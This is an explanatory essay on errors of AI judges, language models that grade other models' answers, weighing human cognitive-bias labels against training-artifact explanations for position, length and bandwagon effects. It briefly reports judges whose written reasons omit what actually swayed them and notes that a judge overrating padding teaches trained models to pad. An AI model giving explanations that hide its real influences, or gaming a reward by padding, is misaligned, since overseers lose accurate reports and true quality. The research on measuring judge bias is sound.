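# Human cognitive bias as an explanation of AI judge errors, and where it misleads

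## What is an AI judge, and why are its errors named after human biases?

An AI judge is a language model that grades the output of other models. A researcher gives it a question and one or more answers, and the judge returns a score or picks the better answer. The practice became common in 2023, mainly because human grading is slow and expensive. Older automatic measures compare an answer's wording with that of a reference answer, so they are of little use for a request such as a travel post about Hawaii, which could have many good answers.

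Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, published prompts that later studies adapted. In condensed form, the pairwise prompt amounts to this:

> Here are a user's question and two answers, A and B. Compare them, then end with the letter of the better answer, or C for a tie.

The scoring prompt shows only one answer:

> Here are a user's question and an answer. Explain briefly how good the answer is, then rate it from 1 to 10.

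The full versions list the qualities to weigh, such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth. The pairwise version also tells the judge to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants.

Researchers use AI judges mainly in benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions for comparing models. Zheng and colleagues wrote 80 such questions and found that the verdicts of GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched each other. This result did a lot to make judges respected. Developers also use judges instead of paid people to label preference data, which consists of pairs of answers to the same question with the preferred one marked. Some use the judge's score directly as a reward in training, so the model changes in whatever way raises the score. A flaw in the judge does more harm in training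 than in a benchmark, because a judge that overrates padding will teach the next model to pad its answers rather than just misrank a few models.

### How a model comes to give verdicts

A language model reads and predicts tokens, which may be words, parts of words or symbols. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. An AI judge produces its verdict in the same way, outputting "A" because that token received a high probability given everything in the prompt.

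Training usually has several stages. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of text, most of it written by people. That text contains facts, grammar and many human opinions about what is good. Instruction tuning continues training on example requests paired with suitable responses. Without it, a model may well follow a question with more questions, since lists of questions are common in text. Preference training then uses preference data, either directly or through a reward model, to make the model more likely to give the kind of answer that people or other models preferred.

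A reward model usually starts as a language model too, but developers replace its next-token output with a single number and train it to give higher numbers to preferred answers. It doesn't write a comparison or explain its score. Developers then train another model to produce answers that score higher. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) counts both prompted models and reward models as judges, calling them "generative" if they write out a verdict and "discriminative" if they only output a score. The difference matters for studying errors because researchers can at least ask a prompted judge to ignore length, while a reward model has no comparable instructions to follow.

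The standard recipe for a reward model rests on a formula named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

P(answer 1 preferred) = sigmoid(score 1 − score 2), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the leader's chance to about 73%, and a lead of two points to about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log sigmoid(score of the preferred answer − score of the rejected one). The predictions depend only on the difference between two scores, so adding five points to every score would not change them, and a score of 3 can only be interpreted by comparing it with another score.

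The labels record which answer won but not why. Suppose that, among pairs that are otherwise alike, the answer with a bulleted list won 65% of the time. The best-fitting scores then give the list a bonus of ln(0.65/0.35), about 0.62 points. The bonus is the same whether the labellers found lists clearer or were tired and picked the answer that looked tidier. If careful writers used more lists, a similar bonus could arise even if no labeller cared about lists. So a reward model learns which features go with winning, and some of those features may have nothing to do with quality.

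### Heuristics and biases in psychology

In psychology, a heuristic is a rule of thumb that replaces a hard judgment with an easier one. *Judgment under uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) introduced the idea with the example of eyesight. People judge an object's distance partly by how sharp it looks, with sharper objects seeming nearer. The rule has some validity, since distant things do look hazier, but it leads people to overestimate distances in poor visibility and underestimate them in good visibility. A cognitive bias is a systematic error of this sort.

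Their main examples concern probability. People told that Steve is shy, tidy and fond of detail tend to think he is more likely to be a librarian than a farmer, although there are far more farmers. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people judge probability by similarity, and Steve's similarity to a typical librarian doesn't depend on how many farmers there are. In one experiment they told some participants that a personality sketch came from a pool of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others that the pool held 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. Both groups gave practically the same estimates, although by Bayes' rule the odds that the sketch described an engineer should have been (0.7/0.3)², or 5.44, times as high for the pool with more engineers.

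This is an explanation in the full sense because it leads to predictions that could have turned out wrong. If people go by similarity, changing the pool should not change their estimates, and it didn't. People also ranked occupations by probability and by similarity in exactly the same order, which is separate evidence that they relied on similarity.

Tversky and Kahneman granted that heuristics are generally useful. Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist in Berlin, goes further and has long argued that a shortcut can beat the more elaborate method it replaces. In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) describe a rule called take-the-best. To guess which of two cities is larger, a person using the rule checks the available cues in order of reliability, decides on the first one that differs between the cities, and ignores the rest. Across 20 studies, the rule predicted more accurately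 than multiple regression while looking up an average of 2.4 cues, compared with 7.7 for regression. Regression weighs every cue, so it also fits chance patterns in a small sample. They also list "imitate the majority" as a sensible rule where the environment changes slowly and information is hard to find. In *The rationality wars*, Gigerenzer (2024) argues that many supposed biases are functional in the real world, though he describes himself as a party to the dispute.

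The criticism in this literature most relevant to AI judges is that a label can be mistaken for an explanation. The gambler's fallacy is the belief that black is due after a run of reds. The hot-hand fallacy is the opposite belief, that a basketball player who has just scored several times will score again. Psychologists have attributed both to "representativeness". Gigerenzer and Brighton object that a word that explains both a phenomenon and its opposite rules nothing out, and *Personal Reflections on Theory and Psychology* (Gigerenzer, 2010) counts one-word explanations among psychology's surrogates for theory. Kahneman and Tversky replied in 1996 that representativeness can be assessed empirically and so needs no definition in advance. That reply seems fair for Steve the librarian, where there were similarity rankings to compare with the probabilities, but it doesn't help when only the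 error has been measured.

### How the names reached AI judges

Early research on AI judges made only modest use of the comparison with human bias. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues described three biases in these judges. To test for one of them, position bias, they showed each judge two similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict in 65.0% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46.2% and Claude-v1 in 23.8%, even though they were instructed to ignore the order. These models have long since been replaced, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest. Zheng and colleagues noted that people show position effects too, but they suspected that the models' bias came from the training data or from processing text left to right.

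"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" tested for verbosity bias using 23 answers that contained a numbered list. It added a reworded copy of the list to the start of each answer, which made the answer longer without adding information. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, while GPT-4 preferred it only 8.7% of the time.

The remaining name, self-enhancement bias, came explicitly from social cognition, the branch of psychology that deals with how people see themselves and others. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than human voters did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher. But both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Zheng and colleagues concluded that they could not tell from their data whether the effect existed. The name is still used, though, and *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) applies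 all three terms to judges that handle images as well as text.

Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) explicitly described AI judges' errors in psychological terms in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*. In their benchmark, CoBBLEr, 16 models compared answers to 50 questions and were tested for six "cognitive biases".

| Label in CoBBLEr | What the experimenters did | What they counted as bias |
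|---|---|---|
| Order bias | Showed each pair in both orders | Choosing the first answer both times, or the last |
| Compassion fade | Replaced aliases with real model names | A departure from the order-bias results |
| Egocentric bias | Included the judge's own answers | Choosing its own answer |
| Salience bias | Compared the lengths of winners and losers | Favouring longer answers, or favouring shorter ones |
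| Bandwagon effect | Added a made-up majority opinion | Choosing the system the majority supposedly liked |
| Attentional bias | Added an irrelevant remark about one system | Choosing the system in the remark |

Koo and colleagues reported strong signs of bias in about 40% of all comparisons. But they also calculated that a judge choosing at random would count as biased about 25% of the time on most of these tests, and 50% of the time on the length test.

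Some of the names had already lost their meaning in psychology. Compassion fade is the decline of empathy as the number of identifiable people in need grows. In CoBBLEr it means that a judge's verdicts change when an answer is labelled "Vicuna" instead of "System Star", which doesn't involve compassion. Salience bias covers both a preference for long answers and a preference for short ones, and Gigerenzer objected to "representativeness" because it covered opposite results in the same way. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found both preferences. Three judges preferred padded answers, with scores between +0.24 and +0.44, while a Claude model slightly preferred shorter ones (−0.12) and GPT-4o was close to neutral.

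*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) doubled the catalogue to twelve biases: position, verbosity, compassion fade, bandwagon, distraction, fallacy oversight, authority, sentiment, diversity, chain of thought, self-enhancement and refinement awareness. In its framework, CALM, one model rewrites answers or prompts to insert a possible source of bias, and the experimenters check whether a judge's verdict changes. Across six judges, between 57% and 83% of verdicts stayed the same in the position test, and between 88% and 98% in the verbosity test. Not all judges favoured their own answers. GPT-4-Turbo scored its own 9% higher than other models scored them, while ChatGPT scored its own 17% lower.

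Ye and colleagues suggest that the judges' inconsistency over emotional text may reflect the affect heuristic, people's habit of letting feelings guide their judgments. But in their tests, the judges tended to mark emotional answers down, most for fearful wording and least for cheerful wording. Marking down emotional prose is different from being swayed by emotion, and a strict copy-editor might do it too.

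### What the bandwagon test measures

The bandwagon prompt is a clear example of the gap between an error's name and the process that produces it. Koo and colleagues define the bandwagon effect as following a collective preference instead of judging independently. They ask the judge which system's response is more coherent, show it the answers of System Star and System Square, and then add a sentence of the form "85% of people believe that System Star is better." Immediately afterward, they tell the judge to reply in the format "System _ is better".

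So the added sentence contains, word for word, a complete reply in the required format. A judge would choose System Star if it gave weight to majorities, repeated the last suitable phrase in its prompt, or favoured whichever system appeared one more time than the other. The test cannot distinguish these causes because it counts only how often the judge picks the system named in the sentence.

Other results in the same study suggest that models can earn the same label for different behavior. Vicuna, a small open model, chose the system named in the sentence 81% of the time when the sentence claimed 85% support, 79% when it claimed 0%, and 78% when it was an irrelevant remark, such as one about the system's taste in fruit. ChatGPT went from 86% to zero when the claimed support dropped to 0%. Both models earned the label "bandwagon" on the original test, but in Vicuna's case the label describes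 the sentence the experimenters added and very little of how the model responded to it.

The sentence may also deserve some weight. If 85% of people really preferred an answer, that would be some evidence for it, and Gigerenzer and Brighton would call following the majority reasonable under the right conditions. Its influence counts as a bias in this test because the statistic is fake and the task is to judge coherence.

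### Defining judge bias without psychology

Zhou and colleagues define bias without reference to minds. Let Q stand for the qualities of the answers that matter to the task, Z for features of the answers that do not matter, such as padding or formatting, and C for the context around them, such as a stray sentence in the prompt. An ideal verdict depends on Q alone. A judge is biased if changes in Z or C systematically shift its verdicts while Q stays fixed. A judge that misses a mistake because it cannot do the arithmetic has misjudged Q, which is an ordinary error rather than a bias. For this reason, they remove fallacy oversight from the list of biases. Chain of thought also seems out of place on the list, since CALM uses that entry to measure how much more accurate a judge becomes when it reasons step by step.

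The way to apply the definition is with counterfactual pairs, two inputs that differ only in the feature under test. The size of the bias is then the average, over many pairs, of

P(judge picks answer 1, feature present) − P(judge picks answer 1, feature absent)

The average has to be distinguishable from the judge's own noise. In CALM, GPT-4-Turbo kept its verdict in 85.8% of cases when the experimenters revealed model names and in 85.6% when they changed nothing, so these figures don't show a bias. The pairs must also hold quality fixed, which is often the hard part. Zheng and colleagues said they left self-enhancement unresolved because they could not easily rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

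A well-made set of counterfactual pairs shows that a feature changes the verdict, in which direction and by how much, but not why. A name like "bandwagon effect" or "self-enhancement" seems to identify the cause, and it creates expectations, such as that a warning that helps people will also help an AI judge. But the judge may have learned a human pattern from human text without the human process behind it, or the error may be an artifact of preference data, answer tokens or architecture that only looks human. For each of the main judge errors, the question is therefore whether the human name explains anything and whether it leads to a fix that works.

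## How could one tell a human-like shortcut from a training artifact?

Calling an AI judge's error a cognitive bias can mean one or more of three things: that its verdicts shift the way a biased person's would, that it learned the error from people through its training text or labels, or that it reaches its verdict as a biased person does, by answering an easier question in place of a hard one. A model trained on human writing could learn to repeat people's errors without using the shortcut that caused them.

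Researchers who call a model's error a cognitive bias don't always mean that human-like cognition causes it. *CogBias* (2026), a benchmark of such errors, uses the term only for behavior that resembles a human bias. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a critique of arguments that language models cannot have minds, suggests defining a cognitive bias as an unexpected but systematic departure from the best possible performance, which assumes nothing about cognition. But the term still suggests a human-like cause. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) separate what a system does from claims about the capacities behind it, and point out that even "ChatGPT says" presents the model as a speaker with intentions. "Defers to authority" attributes considerably more to the model than "says" does.

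The heuristic explanation is a claim about how the judge reaches its verdict, and the inheritance explanation is a claim about where the habit came from. The artifact explanation depends on neither claim and attributes the error to correlations in preference data, to answer tokens or to architecture, any of which could produce it even if people had no such bias. Human-like verdicts are compatible with all three explanations.

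The heuristic and inheritance explanations can also both be true, since a model might learn a shortcut from human text as people learn rules of thumb from one another. Inheritance and artifact are harder to distinguish when the cause is in the preference data. A reward model might favour bulleted lists because tired labellers liked tidy answers, which would be inheritance, or because careful writers happened to use more lists, which would be an artifact. Testing the model would not show which explanation is right without some knowledge of how the labellers worked.

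A single measured bias can also have several causes. Suppose a made-up claim that a majority prefers an answer raises that answer's share of verdicts from 50% to 80%, but only to 60% when the claim is reworded to avoid repeating the words of the required reply. Then the repeated words account for 20 of the 30 points, and the other 10 still need an explanation.

### What each explanation predicts

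The explanations lead to different expectations in at least six kinds of test.

| Test | Heuristic explanation | Inheritance explanation | Artifact explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the effect | The same as in people under matching conditions | The same as in the human text or labels used in training | Either direction, often differing between models |
| Edits that leave people unmoved, such as typos | Little change | Little change, if the model learned the pattern at the level of meaning | Sometimes a large change |
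| Uncertainty about which answer is better | A stronger effect when the answers are hard to compare | No firm prediction | Possibly a constant push towards one answer |
| Renaming the options | No change | Little change | The effect shrinks or reverses if the option names caused it |
| Changed preference data | Little change, if the shortcut does not depend on those labels | A change if the bias came from the labels, little if it came from pretraining text | The effect follows the new correlations if the data caused it |
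| A warning about the bias | Some improvement, if the judge then compares the answers more carefully | Improvement only if the model also learned how people heed such warnings | No reliable improvement, and possibly overcorrection |

Renaming the options is an easy and informative test. A person who follows the majority will do so whether the answers are called A and B or Star and Square. If the judge's error disappears under new names, the old names caused much of it. An error that survives renaming could still come from preference data, so the test can expose one kind of artifact without ruling out the others. Retraining the judge on changed preference data tests that possibility more directly, but it is expensive, and outsiders cannot do it to a commercial model. The judge's response to a warning is weaker evidence than it seems, because an instruction to ignore length may push the judge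 towards short answers, whatever caused the original error.

Because a judge's output is a probability, a feature with a constant effect on the log-odds of an answer, ln(p / (1 − p)), looks much stronger when the judge is unsure. If the feature always adds 1 to the log-odds, an answer with a 50% chance of winning rises to 73%, while one with a 95% chance rises only to about 98%. To support the heuristic explanation, an experimenter has to show that the feature's effect grows with uncertainty even when measured in log-odds.

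### The survey test of 2023

Lindia Tjuatja and colleagues provided the template for this kind of comparison in 2023. They studied language models' answers to survey questions instead of their verdicts on other models' output. Surveys suit this comparison because researchers have documented for decades how wording changes people's answers. People tend to agree with whatever a question asserts, which survey researchers call acquiescence. Their answers also depend on the order of the options and on whether there is a middle option or a "don't know".

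The experiment tested five human response biases, using question pairs in which an edit should shift people's answers in a known direction. It also included three edits, such as typos, that barely affect people's answers. A human-like respondent would shift in the expected direction after the first kind of edit and barely change after the second. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) summarises the study, which ran nine models on 2,578 question pairs and found that they generally did not reproduce the human patterns. Models often moved in the opposite direction from people, and they reacted to the typos. Preference-trained models reacted less than others to the edits that bias people, and more to the harmless ones.

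That last result fits poorly with the heuristic explanation, because if preference training had given the models a human shortcut, or strengthened one they already had, their sensitivities should have become more like people's. It doesn't show that preference data caused the remaining errors, though, because chat models usually go through instruction tuning as well. The models are also old, from the Llama 2 and GPT-3 generation.

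The test's questions also had a weakness. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, objects that the test measured acquiescence by adding phrases such as "wouldn't you agree", and that a plain "yes" to a negative question is ambiguous even between people. The test also used only 176 questions for this bias.

### What newer models do

Braun's larger retest put nearly 38,000 question variations on legal texts to five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. A neutral version asked the model to choose between two words, such as "valid" and "void". Other versions asked whether a clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was valid, and whether the model disagreed. In English, the plain yes/no question produced 31% to 203% more negative answers than the neutral version. Braun concludes that the models lean towards the word "no", whether it expresses agreement or disagreement.

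The counts don't quite support that for the "disagree" version, because Braun compares its "no" answers with neutral answers that mean the opposite. A fairer check is how often a model says "yes" across both versions. A model with no preference for either word would say "yes" to exactly one of "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", so half of its answers would be "yes". In Braun's English counts, GPT-4o said "yes" 49% of the time, but the other four models said it between 60% and 65% of the time, so those four do look acquiescent on this comparison.

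Neither a preference for "no" nor a preference for agreement fits the results for all the versions. On the plain, "agree" and "disagree" questions, the models chose the neutral version's first option less often than they did with the neutral wording. The neutral wording may itself have favoured that option. In German and Polish, Braun found no consistent pattern, which is hard to reconcile with a general human-like tendency to agree.

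In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) extended the 2023 design to nine newer models and 62 questions from the World Values Survey. They expected the models to favour the first option in a list, but all nine favoured the last. People tend to favour early options on paper and late ones when an interviewer reads the list aloud, so either result could count as human-like unless the researchers decide beforehand which situation a prompt resembles. Studies of models also differ in the direction they find, and *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) found a lean towards the first answer, with smaller order effects in larger and instruction-tuned models.

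Typos still changed answers in Rupprecht and colleagues' experiment, and replacing characters had a larger effect than swapping two letters. They suggest that swapped letters are more common in training text, which would mean the models' tolerance depends on exposure. After an edit, the two most robust models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, often gave exactly the same spread of answers in more than half of cases, while the smallest Llama did so in fewer than 5%. Some of that gap is probably noise, because each spread consisted of 25 answers and a model that answers more randomly will seldom match its own spread exactly, even on an unedited question. All nine models were instruction-tuned, so the experiment can't show whether preference training still has the effect that Tjuatja and colleagues reported.

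Some models still favour one answer regardless of the question. Hasan and colleagues asked 29 models, including GPT-5.4-mini, questions such as whether someone who is "probably" going to a party "might" be there. They scored each model by the lower of its accuracies on questions where "yes" was right and questions where "no" was right, so a model that always said "yes" would score zero. Only nine models beat chance. Some leaned strongly towards "yes" and others towards "no". If this were a shortcut that models share with people, most models would presumably lean the same way.

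Most of these studies take the human side of the comparison from earlier research. *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* (Li, Papay and Klinger, 2025) instead gave people and models the same edited instructions for labelling texts by offensiveness and emotion, with ten people for each combination of text and instruction. Both groups changed their answers when the set of labels was replaced, but typos and a reversed label order affected people less than models. A model's reaction to edits that people mostly ignore is therefore better evidence of an artifact than general sensitivity to wording, which people share.

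### Testing the process behind a choice

Even a correct prediction about direction is a rather low bar, since a coin flip would get it right half the time. A theory of how people decide allows a harder test. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, took such a theory from economics and tried it on 12 models in 140,000 choices between a standard product and a premium one. In the theory, the value of a product is

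value = a × quality − b × price

where the weights a and b depend on the setting. Someone buying jam as a treat gives more weight to quality and less to price, while someone restocking the cupboard does the reverse.

Every model chose the premium product more often when the prompt suggested a treat than when it suggested a practical purchase, and the average model did so more than twice as often. By that measure the models look human. But Sun and colleagues also varied price and quality separately, which let them estimate how much weight ten of the models gave to each. Both weights moved as the theory requires in only 26% of the combinations of model and prompt type. In 62%, one weight moved as it does in people and the other did not, and in 12% neither did. Chance alone would get both right 25% of the time, but it would also get both wrong 25% of the time.

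The results on uncertainty were more favourable to a human-like process. The treat prompts had the largest effect where a model had no clear preference beforehand. This pattern also held in log-odds, so it isn't just a result of how probabilities are scaled. Sun and colleagues think the models may be sorting purchases into categories, as people seem to. They also offer a more mundane explanation, that a model told about a treat infers what this customer wants. That wouldn't be a bias, since a good shop assistant would make the same inference.

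The heuristic explanation also predicts that a system with more computation to spare should take fewer shortcuts, since it holds that people take them because their attention is limited. But among the Gemma models, the 27-billion-parameter version was about three times as sensitive to the setting as the 4-billion-parameter one. Letting Qwen models reason before answering did not reduce the effect, and increased it in two of the four models. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) examined mental load and found that models told to act like people mostly failed to match how human bias varied with the complexity of the preceding conversation.

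Another experiment tests inheritance by describing a human bias to a model and seeing whether it copies the behavior. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, told GPT-4o and a Qwen model about an experiment in which people had accepted or refused gambles. Qwen's own choices weighted losses about 1.74 times as heavily as equal gains when the description showed people avoiding losses, and about 0.93 times as heavily when it showed them seeking gains. Whether the experiment had 43 participants or 10,583 made almost no difference.

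The models also copied choices that carried no information. When told that people prefer 12 units of one currency to 11 of another of equal value, they came to favour the first currency, although anyone would choose 12 units over 11. Yechiam and Tarabeih interpret these results as surface copying. That seems right for the currencies, but the neglect of sample size is weaker evidence of it, because Tversky and Kahneman found the same neglect in people. The experiment shows that a model can readily pick up a human pattern described in its prompt. It doesn't show how much of a judge's ordinary error came from picking up such patterns in pretraining.

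### Why "not human" does not mean "mere artifact"

Much of this evidence counts against a human-like process, but Millière and Rathkopf (2024) argue in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* that it would also be a mistake to conclude that the errors must therefore be artifacts. They distinguish performance, how closely behavior meets a standard, from competence, the computational capacity to meet it under ideal conditions. A nervous student, for example, can fail an exam despite knowing the material. Millière and Rathkopf say that experimenters allow for this gap in people but tend to treat a model's failure as a lack of competence.

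Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank's best example for AI judges is a test of whether models could distinguish the grammatical "every child has studied" from "every child have studied". One method showed the model both sentences and asked for the number of the better one. The other compared the probabilities that the model assigned to each sentence, and it often gave better results. Reporting a choice was a separate task that could hide the model's grammatical ability. A pairwise judge also has to report a choice, by reducing its comparison of two long answers to a single letter. It might encode which answer is better and still output the wrong letter.

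Millière and Rathkopf call the neglect of such obstacles "auxiliary oversight". Typos may be another case. A misspelling can break a word into unfamiliar tokens, so a judge might apply a sensible rule to a badly garbled reading of the text. Its sensitivity to typos would then mostly reflect how it reads the text rather than the rule it applies.

Millière and Rathkopf use "mechanistic chauvinism" to mean the assumption that a method is not a real competence if it differs from ours. They judge competence by how general and flexible the procedure is. By that standard, a model that adds numbers by an unfamiliar but general procedure can add, while one that looks up memorised sums cannot, because it has no way to handle a new pair of numbers. Some object that human thought is the only sensible yardstick for systems trained on human text. Millière and Rathkopf reply that human abilities are a good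 starting point for investigation but should not be treated as requirements.

Their argument is about competence, but it also applies to shortcuts. Suppose a judge relies on length only when it can't tell which of two answers is more accurate. It is then using a shortcut, substituting an easy cue for a hard judgment, whether or not people use length in the same way. If people don't, the error would count against the heuristic explanation, which covers only the kind of shortcuts people use, but it wouldn't be an accident of tokens or data either. The three explanations therefore don't cover every possibility.

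Any failure could then be excused by claiming that something obstructed a hidden ability. Millière and Rathkopf discuss such a dispute over letter puzzles. Models did worse when researchers scrambled the alphabet, and critics took this as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Defenders answered that the scrambled version required counting, which models do badly without a programming tool. Such a defense is useful only if it can be tested, for instance by giving the model the tool and checking whether its performance recovers.

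The most useful evidence that a judge's shortcut is human-like would be that it works like a rule. It should persist across new option names, paraphrased instructions and unfamiliar topics, and grow stronger when quality is harder to assess. If the shortcut is at all flexible, it should also respond to evidence. For example, a judge that favors long answers should rely less on length when the prompt includes examples of long answers that are wrong. An error that depends on one label or prompt format, and doesn't change with the cue's reliability, would look much more like an artifact. Millière and Rathkopf also recommend looking inside the model, but caution that a feature researchers find in a network may play no significant part in what the network does.

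### What verdicts alone cannot settle

Lin (2024), in *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*, calls it a fallacy to treat agreement between people and models as evidence of a shared mechanism. For example, a reward model that inherited a preference for lists from people could give the same verdicts as one that acquired it as a training artifact.

Sun and colleagues accept that similar behavior doesn't imply a shared mechanism, but hold that different behavior does imply different mechanisms. That is too strong if "mechanism" means the rule behind a choice. People show opposite order effects when reading and when listening, and nobody takes this as evidence that they have two different minds. A difference in behavior may come from how the prompt is read or how the answer is reported. *CogBias* likewise states that the mechanisms in models differ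 fundamentally from human heuristics. This may well be true, but a behavioral benchmark can't establish it or the reverse.

Asking the judge for its reasons doesn't solve the problem, because its explanation may leave out what influenced it. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), judges favoured answers labelled 2025 over answers labelled 1950, but their written explanations rarely mentioned the date. Researchers can learn more by intervening on a suspected cause, either by retraining the judge on altered preference data or by changing its internal activations, as *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) does. This can show that a particular correlation or internal state contributes to the error. To tell whether it is a human-like shortcut, researchers still need to see what the same process does in cases where people and simpler rules would reach different judgments.

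## Why do judges favour an answer because of its position?

Position bias is a preference for an answer because of its place in the prompt. Psychologists know a good deal about when people favour whatever comes first (primacy) or last (recency), so this bias is well suited to a comparison with human judgment. If an AI judge has a human-like shortcut, it should show primacy and recency under roughly the same conditions as people do.

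### Order effects in people

In memory experiments, people who study a list of words recall the beginning and the end better than the middle. *Lost in the Middle* (Salvatore, Wang and Zhang, 2025) describes research that treats this pattern as a sensible use of limited memory. Recent information is more likely to matter again soon, and the rate at which people forget roughly matches the rate at which topics recur in news articles and emails. If every item on a list is equally likely to matter, people can recall the most items by starting from the beginning.

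The order of evidence also affects judgments, and the effect depends on whether people revise their opinion after each piece or wait until they have heard everything. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) compared two models with people from an earlier experiment in Poland. The participants, who included judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers, read simplified versions of six real criminal cases and rated the defendant's guilt from 1 to 10. Some read the incriminating evidence first and others last. Some also gave a rating halfway through. The table shows how much higher the average final rating was when the incriminating evidence came last.

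| | One rating, at the end | Extra rating halfway |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.84 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o | 1.23 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.23 | 0.60 |

Like people, the models all showed recency, and the extra rating strengthened it in every case. But the extra rating worked differently in GPT-4o. In people, it moved the final rating towards the latest evidence, lowering it by 0.54 when the exonerating evidence came last and raising it by 0.39 when the incriminating evidence did. GPT-4o's final ratings rose in both cases, by 0.70 and 1.27 respectively. Giving an early rating made GPT-4o harsher whatever it read next, as well as increasing the weight of the latest evidence.

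Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths, in *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans*, also varied when the question came, and found that many models behaved differently from people. They report stronger positional biases in newer models than in older ones, whereas Bessis and colleagues found a weaker bias in GPT-5.2 than in GPT-4o. These results don't establish that positional bias is generally falling or rising in newer models.

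Explanations based on memory also transfer poorly to AI judges. Psychologists have suggested that late evidence sways jurors because it is easier to recall when they reach a verdict. An AI judge comparing two answers has the full text of both in its prompt when it writes the verdict. It may use one answer badly, but it hasn't forgotten that answer the way a juror might forget early evidence.

### Which position do judges favour?

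Researchers noticed early on that the order of two answers alone could decide which one a judge preferred. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2024) found that, with ChatGPT as the judge, Vicuna-13B could be made to beat ChatGPT on 66 of 80 questions just by choosing the order of the answers.

Lin Shi and colleagues ran a much larger test in 2025, with 15 judges and over 150,000 verdicts. (Their paper, *Judging the Judges*, has the same title as the 2026 study of padded answers.) They repeated some prompts unchanged to check that the judges weren't answering at random, then swapped the order of the answers. The direction of the bias varied between judges, and between tasks for the same judge.

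More recent results for single models are just as mixed. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the answer shown first in 21 of 29 questions. But in *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries of news articles, 91% of the same model's clearly order-driven verdicts favoured the summary shown second. When @LechMazur (2026) showed models two lightly edited versions of the same story in both orders, GPT-5.4 changed its choice in 66% of the pairs where it made one, more than any other model. Yet in *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark for advertising in AI responses, GPT-5.4 was the only judge without a clear lean in either condition, while most of the others leaned towards the second version. The Gemma 4 model in *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) consistently favoured earlier items, but the size of the effect varied about fivefold with the wording of the prompt.

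Some of this disagreement may come from labels, since prompts usually call the first answer "A" and a model may favour that letter. The quality of the answers could also matter. In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) asked three older models, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B, to choose between job applicants' résumés and between paint colours for a child's room. They sorted the options into four levels of quality and paired options from the same level. All three models favoured the first option when both were good and the second when both were poor, but they switched at different levels. With résumés, GPT-4o-mini favoured the first option only at the top level, while Llama did so at the top two.

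So a judge could favour the first answer in a test with strong answers and the second in a test with weak ones. That might explain some of the conflicting findings on GPT-4o-mini, although nobody seems to have checked. Yin and colleagues suggest that the models compare each option with an implicit standard learned in training, and exaggerate the merits of good options and the faults of poor ones. They admit that this doesn't readily explain the results with three options. GPT-4o-mini always chose the middle colour at the second-lowest level, and Claude 3 Haiku chose it 83% of the time at the lowest. At one level, Llama chose only the first and last colours, equally often.

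The psychologist Nicholas Christenfeld reported in 1995 that people choosing from a row of identical items tend to take one from the middle. Yin and colleagues therefore go too far in regarding the preference for the middle as a kind of error unknown in people. They regard the shift with quality the same way, and it is better evidence against a human-like shortcut because the usual explanations of human order effects don't predict it.

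An average can also hide position bias if a judge favours the first answer in some comparisons and the second in others. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50% when every pair was shown in both orders. Across 21 judges, the gap ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, with GPT-5.4 at 8.3. A large gap shows bias, but a small one could mean that opposite biases cancelled out. Counting how many verdicts change when the answers are swapped is safer. Repeating the same prompt is no substitute, because Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash were almost perfectly consistent on repeated prompts even though they were the most biased judges in the study.

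### Tie-breaking or distortion?

Yin and colleagues distinguish tie-breaking from distortion. In tie-breaking, a judge finds two answers equally good and uses position to choose between them. Always taking the first in such cases would do little harm. Distortion is more serious, because position makes the judge choose an answer that it would otherwise have considered worse.

Shi and colleagues found much more position bias when the answers were close in quality, but this doesn't establish that most of the bias is tie-breaking. They inferred the gap in quality from the judges' own verdicts and counted every changed verdict as half a win for each side. A judge that changed its verdict on every pair would therefore appear to be comparing equally good answers, so some of the relationship follows from the arithmetic. The rest is compatible with distortion, since a small bias can also overturn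 a small but real preference.

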